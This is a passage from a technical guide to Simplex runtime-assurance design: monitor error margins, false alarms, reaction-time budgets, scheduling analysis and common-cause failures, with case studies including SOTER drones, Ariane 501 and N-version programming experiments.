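The limit on the miss rate is the sum of three terms. The first is δ, the target miss rate, which the engineer chooses. The second allows for the limited number of recorded failures. The third is the total variation distance (TV), the largest difference between any event's probability in the calibration data and its probability in real operation. With a target of 5% and 99 recorded failures, the limit is 6% if the real failures resemble the recorded ones. If TV is 0.2, the limit is 26%. The engineer knows the first two terms in advance but generally can't measure the third before deployment.

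Another option is to measure the effect of noise on the whole system. *Cross-Domain Noise Impact Evaluation for Black Box Two-Level Control CPS* (Tan, Liu and colleagues, 2017) describes how to do this for control software whose internal workings are unknown. The method starts from sample states, adds random noise to the software's input, and feeds the software's decisions into a simulator of the machine. Repeating this many times at different noise levels gives a curve of accident risk against noise. An engineer could use the curve to decide whether a cheaper sensor is good enough. However, the method assumes that the software uses only the most recent measurement, so it does not cover an estimator with memory, such as a Kalman filter.

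### What false alarms cost

A larger margin reduces misses but increases false alarms, and even a low false-alarm rate per reading can cause too many needless stops. At 20 readings per second, the rover takes 576,000 readings in an eight-hour shift. If one in 10,000 caused a false switch, the rover would stop needlessly about 58 times. If it really came too close to a wall twice in the same shift, 97% of its switches would be false. Operators would soon ignore or disable the monitor, as the F-16 pilot predicted.

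Making the monitor less sensitive would reduce the number of stops, but it would also let the rover get closer to the wall before switching. Al-Eryani notes that a monitor tuned for a particular false-alarm rate uses up some of the same margin that the switching delay needs. Better sensors can reduce both false alarms and late switches.

A statistical method can limit false alarms over a whole run instead of at each reading. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) applies it to barrier certificates produced by machine learning, which may be wrong. The monitor accumulates evidence against the certificate and triggers a planned intervention when there is enough. In *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (2026), the evidence is a score called wealth, and the monitor raises an alarm when the score reaches 20. If such a score starts at 1 and the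 certificate is valid, the probability that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, however many times the monitor checks.

This kind of alarm has to wait for evidence to build up, so it is unsuitable for stopping the rover at a wall. It is better for detecting that an assumption has gradually become false. For example, it could compare the distance sensor with a second sensor and raise an alarm if the errors exceed 0.1 m more often than they should. In a position paper, Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues propose a broader version that has a separate monitor for each design-time assumption. Each monitor estimates the confidence that its assumption still holds, and the system combines these estimates.

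### Obstacles the monitor never sees

So far, we have assumed that the monitor's input includes the wall. In many robots and self-driving cars, a neural network produces the list of obstacles. If the primary and the monitor both use that list and an obstacle is missing from it, the primary drives towards the obstacle and the monitor allows it. A margin of 0.1 m doesn't help, because the monitor has no distance to that obstacle to add it to.

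Perception Simplex solves this by giving the monitor a separate way to detect obstacles. Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, describe this earlier design and then extend it. (Lui Sha, who originated the Simplex principle, is one of the authors.) The monitor uses lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses, and a conventional algorithm that groups nearby laser returns into objects. The algorithm doesn't identify what an object is, but an analysis of its geometry guarantees that it will detect any obstacle whose height y and distance x satisfy

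y ≥ kx + c,

where k and c depend on the sensor and the algorithm's settings. An obstacle has to be taller to be detectable from farther away.

This condition also limits the vehicle's speed, because the vehicle must be able to stop within the distance at which detection is guaranteed. For instance, if the rover's monitor could reliably detect a box only within 3 m, the rover could drive at no more than about 3.1 m/s with the error margins used above. If the neural network misses an obstacle that the lidar algorithm detects, the monitor brakes to a full stop.

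Perception Simplex treats everything in its field of view as being in the vehicle's path, so it may brake for a car parked in the next lane.

### Letting the monitor use some learned perception

Synergistic Simplex reduces this unnecessary braking by letting the monitor and the learned software exchange information. In one direction, the monitor sends the primary's planner the obstacle it missed and requests a new plan. If the new plan passes the monitor's check, the vehicle follows it; otherwise the backup brakes. The safety proof is simple because the monitor checks every command before the vehicle carries it out, but the proof doesn't set a deadline for the new plan, which a real implementation would need.

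The monitor, in turn, uses the neural network's lane markings. It brakes for an obstacle in the vehicle's own lane, only releases the throttle for one in an adjacent lane, and ignores anything farther away. Using the network's output this way is more controversial because safety standards normally keep unverified information out of the verified part of a system.

Bansal and colleagues represent the software as a graph whose arrows show where a fault in one function can spread to another. They then derive a rule for which learned outputs the monitor may use:

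- It may use a function that has no path to or from the learned obstacle detector, such as lane detection.
- It may not use a function that feeds the obstacle detector, because one fault could then mislead both the detector and the monitor.
- They exclude functions that depend on the obstacle detector, because these would create a loop that their analysis does not cover.

The lane information was tested in CARLA, a driving simulator, with a neural network driver called TransFuser++. To imitate a missed obstacle, the tests replayed the driver's actions from an empty road with an obstacle now present. Each system drove each scenario ten times.

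With the obstacle in the vehicle's own lane, the neural network alone crashed every time. Perception Simplex and Synergistic Simplex never crashed, although neither finished the route, because a run ended when the vehicle stopped. With the obstacle close by in the next lane, the results were:

| System | Collisions | Routes completed | Average time for completed routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network alone | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10.5 s |
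| Perception Simplex | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 15.3 s |
| Synergistic Simplex (lane information only) | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 15.1 s |

TransFuser++ cannot accept new constraints from the monitor, so Bansal and colleagues tested replanning in a different simulator, nuPlan. There, the vehicle completed 29 of 39 routes with an undetected obstacle in its lane. It succeeded when the planner had begun to change lanes before the vehicle reached the braking zone. No experiment tested both directions of communication together.

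The lane information clearly reduced unnecessary stops in these tests, but the tests provide little evidence about safety on real roads. The CARLA runs took place in daylight, in clear weather and without other traffic. The proof covers only obstacles that are stationary or moving away from the vehicle, and it assumes that the sensors work. Both the neural network and the monitor use lidar, so a failed lidar could affect both, much as the X-31's false airspeed reached every function that relied on it.

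Synergistic Simplex also depends on correct lane detection. Bansal and colleagues argue that this adds no new kind of failure, because a car with faulty lane detection is already unsafe and Perception Simplex gives no guarantee in that case either. But if the network misses a stopped car and also misplaces the lane boundary, so that the car appears to be in the next lane, Synergistic Simplex would only release the throttle, whereas Perception Simplex would still brake.

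Their formulas include this added risk, which they describe as marginal. Its size depends on how easily faults spread from the lane detector to the monitor. Suppose both detectors have failed, and a lane fault misleads the monitor half the time. If a lane fault alone causes an accident 10% of the time and an unprotected obstacle fault causes one 90% of the time, the probability of an accident is 10% with Perception Simplex, 51% with Synergistic Simplex and 91% with no monitor.

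How often both detectors fail together is therefore crucial, but the graph rule does not determine this. Under the rule, lane and obstacle detection count as independent if neither depends on the other's output, even if both use the same camera image, so glare could disable both. An assessor should ask for measurements of how often they fail together, particularly when one neural network produces both outputs.

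## Making sure the backup takes over in time

The rover's threshold of 1.36 m allows for sensor errors, but it is based on a reaction time of 0.05 s. The rover takes 20 readings per second, so the gap between two readings is already 0.05 s, which leaves no time for the monitor's computation, the message to the backup or the response of the brakes. With a more realistic reaction time of 0.25 s, the threshold becomes 2.04 m.

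The rover needs 45 cm of the extra 68 cm because it travels for longer before the brakes act, and the other 23 cm because it then has to stop from a higher speed. If the engineer left the threshold at 1.36 m, a rover with the worst sensor errors would hit the wall at about 1.6 m/s if the primary was accelerating it.

### A budget for the reaction time

The reaction time starts at the last reading that passed the monitor's test. The rover may cross the threshold immediately afterwards, but the monitor cannot detect this until the next reading. The other delays then follow one after another. These are plausible figures for the rover:

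| Part of the delay | Typical | Worst case | How to find the worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling: waiting for the next reading | 50 ms | 50 ms | Check the sensor's schedule against logged timestamps |
| Estimation: turning the reading into a distance and speed | 10 ms | 20 ms | Compare the estimate with a known motion |
| The monitor's computation | 8 ms | 10 ms | Analyse the longest path through the program, with interruptions |
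| Communication | 2 ms | 10 ms | Calculate the longest wait on a fully loaded network |
| Scheduling: waiting for the backup to run and finish | 35 ms | 75 ms | Calculate it from the timing of every task on the processor |
| Actuator response: brakes reaching full force | 45 ms | 85 ms | Measure the force with cold, worn brakes and a low battery |
| Total | 150 ms | 250 ms | |

One lost reading would add another 50 ms, or 18 cm of distance. The engineer therefore has to decide how many readings in a row may go missing before the monitor switches to the backup.

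It is reasonable to assume that every delay will be at its worst at the same moment, because the delays often have a common cause. A burst of network traffic can hold up the order to the backup and also interrupt the processor, which slows both the monitor and the backup. The primary can also make the delays longest just when the machine needs the backup, because an unverified program that has started to misbehave may be using far more processor time than usual.

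An engineer who used the typical total of 0.15 s would set the threshold at 1.69 m, and in the worst case the rover would hit the wall at about 1.2 m/s. Someone who wants a smaller margin than the worst cases require can measure how often the whole response is late and include that probability in the mission's failure limit. The guarantee is then no longer absolute.

Averages can hide very long delays. Jäger and colleagues timed 81,749 decisions by their robot's monitor. The slowest took the 4.13 ms mentioned earlier, which was about 100 standard deviations above the average and would have been ruled out by a bell curve fitted to the same data. The delay was harmless in a 50 ms control period, but nobody knows whether the next 80,000 decisions would include a slower one. Jäger and colleagues call for a formal timing analysis.

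### Calculating how long the backup has to wait

The longest time an engineer has observed is only a lower limit on the longest time possible. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (Musau, Hamilton and colleagues, 2022) therefore reports a "maximal observed" time for its monitor rather than the longest possible time. The monitor relies on the Robot Operating System (ROS), a common framework for passing messages between robot programs, and ROS's behaviour varies too much for the researchers to examine every case.

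On a simpler system, an engineer can calculate the limit. Suppose one processor always runs the most important task that is ready. The backup's response time, R, is the time from when it becomes ready until it finishes:

R = C + Σ ⌈R/Tⱼ⌉ Cⱼ

Here C is the longest time the backup needs on an otherwise idle processor. Each higher-priority task j runs for at most Cⱼ, once every Tⱼ, so it can interrupt the backup ⌈R/Tⱼ⌉ times, where the brackets mean rounding up. Because R is on both sides, the engineer starts with R = C and repeats the calculation until R stops changing.

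Suppose the rover's backup needs 9 ms. The monitor takes 7 ms every 50 ms, and the device drivers, the programs that operate the network and other hardware, take 3 ms every 10 ms. The successive answers are 9, 19, 22 and 25 ms, after which they stop changing. If the backup runs every 50 ms and the order arrives just too late for one run, it can wait 50 ms for the next run to begin and another 25 ms for that run to finish, which gives the 75 ms in the table.

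Without the drivers, the calculation would have given 16 ms instead of 25 ms. Baker, Wang and Stanovich, in *Fitting Linux Device Drivers into an Analyzable Scheduling Framework*, warn against leaving them out: an analysis of a program's timing has to include the operating system beneath it, and the drivers have to behave in a way that fits the analysis. (Contention for memory between processor cores can also lengthen each task's running time.)

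Changing the order of the tasks can remove most of this delay. In the single-processor design by Abdi and colleagues described earlier, the backup runs first in every cycle, so its command is ready before the monitor decides. If this order saved the rover the full 75 ms, the threshold would fall to 1.78 m. The command would be slightly old, which doesn't matter for a backup that always brakes fully but could matter for one that steers.

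### When the decision is the fastest part

Other parts of the response can take much longer than the monitor's code, where engineers naturally concentrate. *Taming the Agentic RAN* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) measured this in a test mobile phone network where two automated agents adjusted the same radio resources and an arbiter accepted or rejected each change. Like a Simplex monitor, the arbiter stood between untrusted controllers and the system they controlled.

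The arbiter made its decision in negligible time. Delivering an accepted change to the base station took a median of 265 ms, with a range of 217 to 339 ms over 750 measurements, because the base station's software read the change from a file that it reloaded periodically. If the rover's brake command took 339 ms to arrive instead of 10 ms, the rover's threshold would be 3.28 m, and a faster monitor would hardly help. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang point out that a production network would deliver changes by a different route, so these delivery times apply only to the test system.

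Slow physical responses can be even more expensive. Jäger and colleagues' monitor predicts where the robot will be after a chosen look-ahead time and lets the primary continue only if a backup could recover from there. In an idealised simulation, looking ahead by one control period of 0.05 s kept the robot within 1 m of its path in all 4,000 runs. They then introduced faults into the primary on the real robot:

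| Look-ahead | Largest distance from the path (limit 1 m) |
|---|---|
| 0.05 s | 11.44 m |
| 0.25 s | 2.31 m |
| 0.50 s | 1.11 m |
| 0.75 s | 0.68 m |

The decision never took more than about 4 ms, yet the robot needed a look-ahead of more than half a second to stay within the limit in every test. The model left out wheel slip, actuator delay and limits on acceleration. The look-ahead is a margin found by trial and error, and it may be too small on a wetter surface or with a heavier load. It also can't be used as a measurement of actuator delay, because the experiment does not show how much each omission contributed. An assessor should ask for the actuator's response to be measured separately.

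### How SOTER's drones crashed after a correct decision

The clearest evidence of backups running too late comes from simulated drone tests of SOTER, a programming framework by Desai and colleagues. Over 104 hours, a surveillance drone flew about 1,500 km between random points in a city. The backups took over and averted a potential failure 109 times, and the drone crashed 34 times. In every crash, the monitor had triggered the switch, but the backup did not run in time for the drone to recover.

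That is about one crash every three hours. If the 109 successes exclude the crashes, as the wording suggests, nearly a quarter of the switches came too late.

SOTER has a timing rule that should have prevented this. The monitor runs once every Δ seconds and looks two periods ahead. It leaves the primary in command only if

Reach(x, 2Δ) ⊆ R,

where R is again the recoverable set. (Desai and colleagues call it the safe set, but they require the backup to be able to keep the drone inside it.) The backup must also run at least once every Δ.

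Suppose the test passes at time 0. The drone will then stay in recoverable states until 2Δ, whatever the primary does. The monitor runs again at Δ. If the test now fails, the monitor triggers the switch. The backup runs at least once in the full period that remains, so it takes control by 2Δ, while it can still keep the drone safe.

The look-ahead therefore covers one period of waiting for the monitor and one of waiting for the backup. It does not cover computation time or message delays, because SOTER's formal model treats each step as instantaneous. Old sensor data and slow actuators also require extra time unless the drone model includes them. With a period of 50 ms, the rule would give the rover a look-ahead of 0.1 s, less than half of its budget.

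In the drone tests, however, the rule failed because the backup did not run on schedule. The software used the timers of an ordinary operating system. Such a timer makes a program ready to run at the right moment, but the operating system may run other programs first, with no fixed limit on the delay. In Desai and colleagues' example program, the monitor runs every 150 ms and the backup every 60 ms, so the backup should have had at least 90 ms to spare. If the tests used the same settings, some delays must have been longer than 90 ms.

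Desai and colleagues believe that a real-time operating system, which is designed to run urgent tasks within known time limits, would prevent these crashes. This is plausible, but they left it for future work and did not report how late the backup was. Even on a real-time system, the backup could be late if it had a lower priority than a busy route planner.

### What later frameworks changed

The published follow-ups made such systems easier to program, but they provide little evidence that the timing problem was solved. *SOTER on ROS* (Shivakumar, Torfah and colleagues, 2020) moved the framework to ROS and tested it on simulated robots. Its monitor looks ahead by a number of waypoints (points along the planned route) rather than by a length of time. Looking two waypoints ahead kept a drone farther from the walls than looking one ahead. But the time between waypoints depends on their spacing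 and the drone's speed, so looking ahead by a set number of them does not guarantee the backup any particular amount of time to act. The paper describes the monitor's decisions as nearly instantaneous but gives no timing measurements.

ULGEN (Yalcinkaya, Torfah and colleagues, 2023), a later framework that shares two authors with SOTER, can run a monitor when an event occurs as well as at fixed intervals, which could shorten the wait for the next check. Programs can also give messages priorities, so an emergency order does not have to queue behind routine data. Priorities reduce the usual delay, but the engineer still has to calculate the longest possible delay.

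Another approach is to design backups for the processor time available. A controller that works when it runs every 20 ms may be unstable when it runs every 100 ms, because the machine moves too far between corrections. *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems* (2026) describes a method that produces a set of backups for different sampling periods and a rule for choosing between them within a resource limit. This helps if the processor is predictably busy, but not if the operating system delays the chosen backup unexpectedly.

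On the rover, a separate hardware timer could apply the brakes if the backup's command did not arrive by its deadline. This would limit the delay even if the processor stopped. A drone has no equally simple safe action, since cutting its motors would make it fall.

### Monitors that compute reachable states as they run

The rover's monitor only has to evaluate a short formula. Some monitors for more complicated machines compute the states the machine could reach while it is running, so they can use its exact situation instead of assumptions made at design time. *Real-Time Reachability for Verified Simplex Design* (2016) combined this method with calculations made in advance and applied both to an inverted pendulum, a pole that a motor keeps upright. The region from which the backup could provably recover was more than twice as large as with an earlier method. The program was small enough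 to run on embedded processors, including simple microcontrollers.

The disadvantage is that the machine keeps moving during the computation. At the rover's new threshold, it travels about 3.5 cm farther for every extra 10 ms of reaction time. A more precise computation is worthwhile only if it shrinks the predicted region by more than the distance the rover travels during the extra computing time.

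Musau and colleagues tested this kind of monitor on a one-tenth-scale racing car. Every 50 ms, the monitor computed where the car could go in the next second if the primary's current command stayed the same. It covered these positions with boxes that were always slightly too large. It started with ten boxes, then repeatedly halved the time step and recomputed with twice as many, which fit more tightly. Before each repetition, it estimated whether there was enough time left to finish.

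The car ran ordinary Linux, which cannot guarantee that the program will finish on time. The results on its onboard computer, from 30 one-minute runs at each setting, were:

| Speed | Time limit | Average time | Longest time in a run, averaged over runs | Checks over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m/s | 10 ms | 5.1 ms | 10.9 ms | 0.58% |
| 0.5 m/s | 25 ms | 10.4 ms | 24.4 ms | 0.00% |
| 1.0 m/s | 10 ms | 5.6 ms | 14.4 ms | 1.61% |
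| 1.0 m/s | 25 ms | 9.4 ms | 31.6 ms | 0.03% |

The average check finished well within the limit at every setting, but three of the four settings had late checks. At 20 checks per second, even a late rate of 0.03% means about one late check every three minutes. On the laptop used for the simulations, the rate reached 2.8%, or about one every two seconds. At 1 m/s with the 25 ms limit, the longest times varied widely between runs (standard deviation 17.8 ms), so the slowest single check probably took much longer than 31.6 ms.

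A check can run late without causing a crash. The 25 ms limit was half the control period, so a check that took 32 ms still finished before the next one was due. But an engineer who budgeted the average of 9.4 ms instead of 31.6 ms would set the rover's threshold about 8 cm too close to the wall.

Repeating the computation lets the monitor handle a deadline safely. Because the boxes always overestimate where the car can go, the monitor can leave the primary in command after any completed pass that finds no collision. If time runs out during a later pass, the monitor can use the result of the last completed one. If it has not completed any, it should switch to the backup. An unfinished pass cannot rule out a collision, because one might be in a part the program has not checked yet.

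### What the backup remembers when it takes over

A backup that starts on time can still give a bad first command. Many controllers have an integral term, which adds up past errors so that the controller can correct small, persistent ones. If the backup runs in the background while the primary is in command, its integral term adds up errors that the backup can't correct.

Suppose the rover's backup is meant to hold a speed of 1 m/s before it stops, and the primary drives at 0.5 m/s for 20 s. The backup accumulates an error of 0.5 m/s × 20 s = 10 m. If its integral term requests 0.1 m/s² for each metre, then when the backup takes over, it will start by requesting an extra 1 m/s² of acceleration towards the wall. Its code would be correct, and it might have passed every test that started with no accumulated error.

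SOTER's design makes this possible. Both controllers keep running, and the monitor only enables the output of one of them. This has the advantage that the backup's data are fresh when it takes over. If the backup started only when the monitor called it, any estimator inside it would need time to settle, and that time would belong in the reaction time. (The same is true of a restart.)

The simplest remedy is to use a backup without memory, such as full braking. A backup with memory can clear it when taking over, or continually adjust it to match the command the machine is actually receiving. Otherwise, the state in the safety proof has to include the backup's memory as well as the machine's position and speed. A position is recoverable only if the backup can recover from it with whatever its memory contains at that moment.

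### Sudden changes of command

When the rover's backup takes over from an accelerating primary, the requested acceleration jumps from +1 to −2 m/s². This jump can make the wheels skid or a tall load tip over, and the simple braking model doesn't include either effect. The engineer can make the change gradual, but the rover then needs more distance to stop. Spreading the change evenly over 0.2 s would move the threshold from 2.04 m to 2.39 m.

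Some designs avoid the jump by blending the two commands as the machine approaches danger:

u = (1 − σ)u₁ + σu₂

A system can hand over gradually by blending the primary's command with the backup's, raising the backup's weight from 0 to 1. Jäger and colleagues warn that the two commands can cancel each other out. If the primary steers left around a post and the backup steers right, an equal blend drives straight into it. The backup's proof does not cover such a blend, so a blended system needs its own proof. A backup that brakes gradually is easier to verify, because it still has full control.

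### Preventing rapid switching

Each return to the primary risks another late switch, so SOTER sets two conditions. First, starting from any state in the smaller region where the primary may resume, the machine must stay recoverable for 2Δ under any command. This gives the primary at least one full period before the backup has to intervene again. Second, the backup must be able to bring the machine into that region eventually and keep it there for at least one period.

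The size of the region affects performance. In one drone test by Desai and colleagues, journeys averaged 10 s with the unsafe primary alone, 24 s with the backup alone and 14 s with SOTER switching between them. A larger region and a shorter period give the primary more time in control, but can also cause more switches.

A simpler rule is a minimum dwell time, which keeps the backup in command for a fixed time. Musau and colleagues used a version in which the car returned to its primary only after the primary's commands had passed the safety check for 30 periods in a row (1.5 s).

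The right dwell time depends on how long a change takes to affect the readings. The agents in Hashemi Natanzi and Tang's network acted every 5 s, but the full loop from observation to effect took an estimated 7 s, so an agent could act again before the result of its last change appeared in the readings. The arbiter allowed no second change to the same setting for 8 s, and the test software would not start if this time was shorter than the estimated loop. The same startup check would be useful in a Simplex system. The repeated swings in the network's shared resource limit fell from 8.4 resource blocks (units of radio capacity) to 0.4, but the dwell time was probably not the main reason. It accounted for only 11 of the arbiter's 548 rejections, and the others were for changes that would have broken a resource limit.

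A dwell time cannot replace a proper release condition. If the rover's primary drove at the wall each time it regained control, a dwell time of 1.5 s would only delay each new attempt.

The dwell time must also apply only to switching from the backup to the primary. If the monitor had to leave the primary in command for at least 1.5 s, a rover moving at 2 m/s could travel more than 3 m before the monitor could stop it.

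## Finding faults that disable the primary and the backup together

Suppose the rover's primary, backup and brakes all draw power through the same fuse. If the fuse blows, the rover rolls into the wall, even with a correct threshold, a fast monitor and a reaction time of 0.25 s. This is a common-cause fault, one event that disables two components whose failures were treated as independent in the safety argument. A hazard analysis can list such faults, but the engineer still has to find the ones in a particular machine and work out how much they matter.

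### Tracing what both controllers need

The engineer can diagram what the backup depends on by starting with the last thing that has to happen, which for the rover is the brakes gripping, and working backwards. The brakes need a source of force and a command. The command comes from the backup, which needs a processor, an operating system and power. That command reaches the brakes only if the monitor triggers the switch to the backup, and the monitor needs sensor readings. Each branch continues until it reaches something outside the machine, such as a battery charger or a requirements document. The engineer diagrams the primary in the same way and marks everything that appears in both diagrams.

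For each marked item, the engineer asks what one failure would take away and what could still stop the machine. If the rover's software all runs on one computer, the answers might be:

| What both controllers need | What one failure takes away | What could still stop the rover |
|---|---|---|
| Power | Both controllers, the monitor and any brake that needs electricity | Brakes that springs apply when the power fails |
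| Clock | All scheduled software | A timer with its own clock that applies the brakes |
| Processor | Both controllers and the monitor | The same timer |
| Operating system | Both controllers and the monitor, or only the backup's turn to run | The same timer, if only the backup can reset it |
| Software libraries | Both controllers, if the same input crashes the same routine | A backup that does not use the library |
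| Sensors | The primary's information about the wall and the monitor's reason to switch | A second type of sensor, and a rule to brake if the two disagree |
| Actuators | Some or all of the braking force | A second brake, or a larger threshold if some force remains |
| Model of the machine | The basis for the threshold and the backup's proof | Regular measurement of the real braking force |
| Written requirements | Protection against any hazard they omit | A safeguard based on a separate hazard analysis |

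An item can fail without stopping. For example, if the clock runs 10% slow, the software's deadline checks run slow too, so a reaction it measures as 0.25 s really takes 0.28 s.

Some shared causes of failure do not appear on any wiring diagram. If a technician calibrates two distance sensors against the same wrong mark on the floor, both sensors will have the same error. An update installed on two computers on the same night can stop both.

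Separate hardware eliminates some of the entries in the table. *S3A* (2012) describes a version of Simplex that moves the backup and the monitor to a dedicated chip, so they no longer share the primary's processor. The last four rows would still apply to this design.

Bansal and colleagues bar the monitor from using any function that feeds the learned obstacle detector, because a shared input can completely invalidate a guarantee. If the monitor used such a function, and both that function and the detector failed, the probability of an accident would be the probability that the fault spreads to the monitor multiplied by the probability that a missed obstacle leads to an accident. With values of 50% and 90%, that is 45%. If the monitor did not use the function, the probability of an accident would be zero in their model.

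### How much a small overlap costs

Suppose the rover's primary fails dangerously once per 1,000 hours, and the backup fails on 1 demand in 10,000. If the failures are independent, both controllers fail together at a rate of 10⁻³ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁷ per hour. If 1% of the primary's failures also disable the backup, these shared failures alone occur at a rate of 10⁻³ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁵ per hour, 100 times higher. A fleet of 1,000 rovers that each work 2,000 hours a year would average one double failure every five years with independent failures, and 20 a year with the shared ones.

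For small probabilities, the rate is approximately

λ(q + β),

where λ is the primary's failure rate, q is the probability that the backup fails independently when called, and β is the fraction of primary failures that also disable the backup. When β is much larger than q, improving the backup achieves almost nothing. In this example, a backup that was ten times more reliable would reduce the rate of double failures by less than 1%.

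β is very hard to measure. If an engineer examines 300 primary failures and finds that none would have disabled the backup, β could still be as high as 1% (at 95% confidence). To show that β is below 1 in 10,000, the engineer would need about 30,000 such failures, which would take 30 million hours of operation. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, similarly conclude that, at the reliability life-critical systems need, no experiment can justify the assumption that separately written programs fail independently.

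Deliberately causing failures is faster, but it tests only the failures someone has thought of. An assessor given a value for β should therefore ask for the traced diagram the value is based on.

### Faults that stay hidden in an idle backup

When the primary fails, the rover usually misbehaves and somebody notices. A fault in an idle backup has no visible effect until the monitor switches to the backup, possibly months later.

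Suppose such faults occur at a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour, and a test every T hours finds them so that someone can repair them. A fault can occur at any time between two tests, so on average it stays hidden for T/2. The fraction of time for which the backup is unavailable is therefore about

10⁻⁵ × T/2.

Testing every 1,000 hours leaves the backup unavailable 0.5% of the time, and testing every 10 hours leaves it unavailable 0.005% of the time. The first figure may look small, but it is 50 times the 1 in 10,000 chance of failure assumed above. If that chance covers only failures at the moment of the switch, the hidden faults add to it, and the rates of double failure per hour become:

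| Primary failures that also disable the backup | Test every 1,000 hours | Test every 10 hours |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 1 in 10,000 | 5.2 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 1 in 100 | 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ |

Frequent testing reduces the rate at which the primary and backup fail together by a factor of 34 if their failures are independent, but only by a third if 1% of the failures are shared. The engineer therefore has to deal with both independent and shared failures.

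The test also has to cover the whole path from the monitor's command to the brakes. Suppose a test every 10 hours finds 90% of hidden faults, and the rest remain until the next overhaul, which happens every 10,000 hours. The remaining 10% alone make the backup unavailable 0.5% of the time, the same as testing everything only once every 1,000 hours.

A good test for the rover would be to trigger the backup at low speed before each shift and measure how quickly the rover stops. A design that runs the backup in every cycle, such as the one by Abdi and colleagues, can detect a crashed backup program almost immediately, but it does not test the brakes.

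### Ariane 501

On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 40 seconds after the start of its flight sequence. It carried two inertial reference systems, which measure a rocket's orientation and movement. One was active and the other was on standby, so the main computer could switch to it if the first failed. Their hardware and software were identical.

*Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Ariane 501 Inquiry Board, 1996) traces the loss of the rocket to the same software error in both inertial reference units. Each unit failed to convert a number related to horizontal velocity to a 16-bit integer because the number was above the maximum of 32,767. The specification required a unit to shut down its processor after any such error. The standby unit shut down first and the active one about 0.05 s later, so the main computer had no working unit to switch to. The computer processed the active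 unit's diagnostic output as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not happened.

Neither unit had a hardware fault. The Board blamed the shutdown rule on a culture of designing only for random hardware failures. An identical spare is a sensible precaution against those, because a worn part in one unit does not imply a worn part in the other. But a design mistake is present in both identical units, so the same input triggers it in both.

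The engineers had several chances to find this fault. They had identified seven variables at risk of a similar error but protected only four, to limit the processor's workload. They believed that physical limits or a large margin would keep the other three in range. That was true of Ariane 4, for which the software was written, but Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast. The partners had agreed to leave the new trajectory out of the inertial units' requirements. The full simulations of the flight used a software substitute for the units, so the real ones were never tested on the new trajectory on the ground. The failed calculation was not needed in flight, because it served to align the unit before launch.

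Anyone reusing a component in a Simplex system could apply two of the Board's recommendations directly by documenting every restriction on the component's use and checking its hidden assumptions against data from the new machine.

The Board also recommended that sensors keep sending their best estimate after an error, which makes sense for a rocket that has to keep steering. But the rover can stop, so its sensors should mark doubtful readings to let the monitor trigger the brakes. Without the mark, the monitor could treat a doubtful estimate as a good one.

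### Whether separately written programs fail separately

In N-version programming, several teams write programs from the same specification to avoid the shared mistakes of identical programs, and the system uses the majority's answer. NASA's *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* cautions that the benefit of spare hardware does not automatically carry over to this method. Hardware parts wear out independently, whereas design faults may not cause independent failures.

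*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1985) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs, each of which used radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor missile. After a 200-case acceptance test, every program ran on the same million inputs.

The programs were individually reliable. They failed on 0.07% of inputs on average, and six never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) calculates that this would have happened on about 127 inputs if the failures had been independent.

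Voting still reduced the average failure rate to 0.00004 for groups of three programs, about 17 times lower than the 0.0007 for a single program. If failures had been independent, the rate would have been about 3 × 0.0007², or 0.0000015, nearly 500 times lower than for a single program. A safety case that assumed independence would therefore have greatly underestimated the failure rate.

Algirdas Avizienis, one of the method's inventors, and three of his former students at UCLA argued that the experiment's programming was casual, its testing inadequate and its problem too small. They also argued that their own work had given different results. One UCLA study had found only one identical pair among 82 faults removed before acceptance.

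Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, made several points in response:

- The students had tested their programs before the acceptance test, and the programs failed less often than those in the UCLA experiments that had published failure rates.
- Counting identical faults does not test independence. Different mistakes in unrelated parts of two programs can make both fail on the same input.
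- The UCLA study's 64-page specification prescribed the algorithms in detail, which left little room for the programs to differ.
- A NASA study of 20 programs from four universities, whose team included one of the critics, also found that failures were not independent.

The reply is convincing on the narrow question of independence, because the critics had not published a statistical test of their own. It is less clear how much diversity helps in practice. Cai, Lyu and Vouk, who compared later data with the NASA project, still called the correlation of faults debatable. Knight and Leveson also acknowledged that all these experiments used students, and nobody knows whether professionals would make more or fewer of the same mistakes.

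AI has made the experiment much easier to repeat. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, 2026) gave the original specification to AI coding agents that used 23 models and wrote in three programming languages. Of the 69 programs requested, 48 passed the acceptance test. Two or more of those 48 failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with the 115 expected if the programs failed independently.

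Programs written in different languages or by different agents often failed on the same inputs. Among pairs of programs in different languages that both failed at least once, more than half failed on exactly the same inputs. The most common mistake was to draw a circle through three points when the specification called for the smallest circle containing them.

Voting among three programs reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131. That improvement is partly due to one very poor program, which failed 10,469 times and accounts for more than half of the single-program average. Voting is good at overriding the errors of one bad program, but it cannot correct a mistake that most of the programs share.

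Simplex gets its diversity from a backup that does a simpler job than the primary and that engineers verify, so these experiments do not measure how often the two would fail together. They are more relevant where two programs do the same difficult calculation, such as separate estimators that compute the distance to the wall for the primary and the monitor. If AI models write both estimators, using models from two developers may help a little. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more strongly correlated between models from the same developer, but also between models that were individually accurate.

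### When damage makes the backup's model wrong

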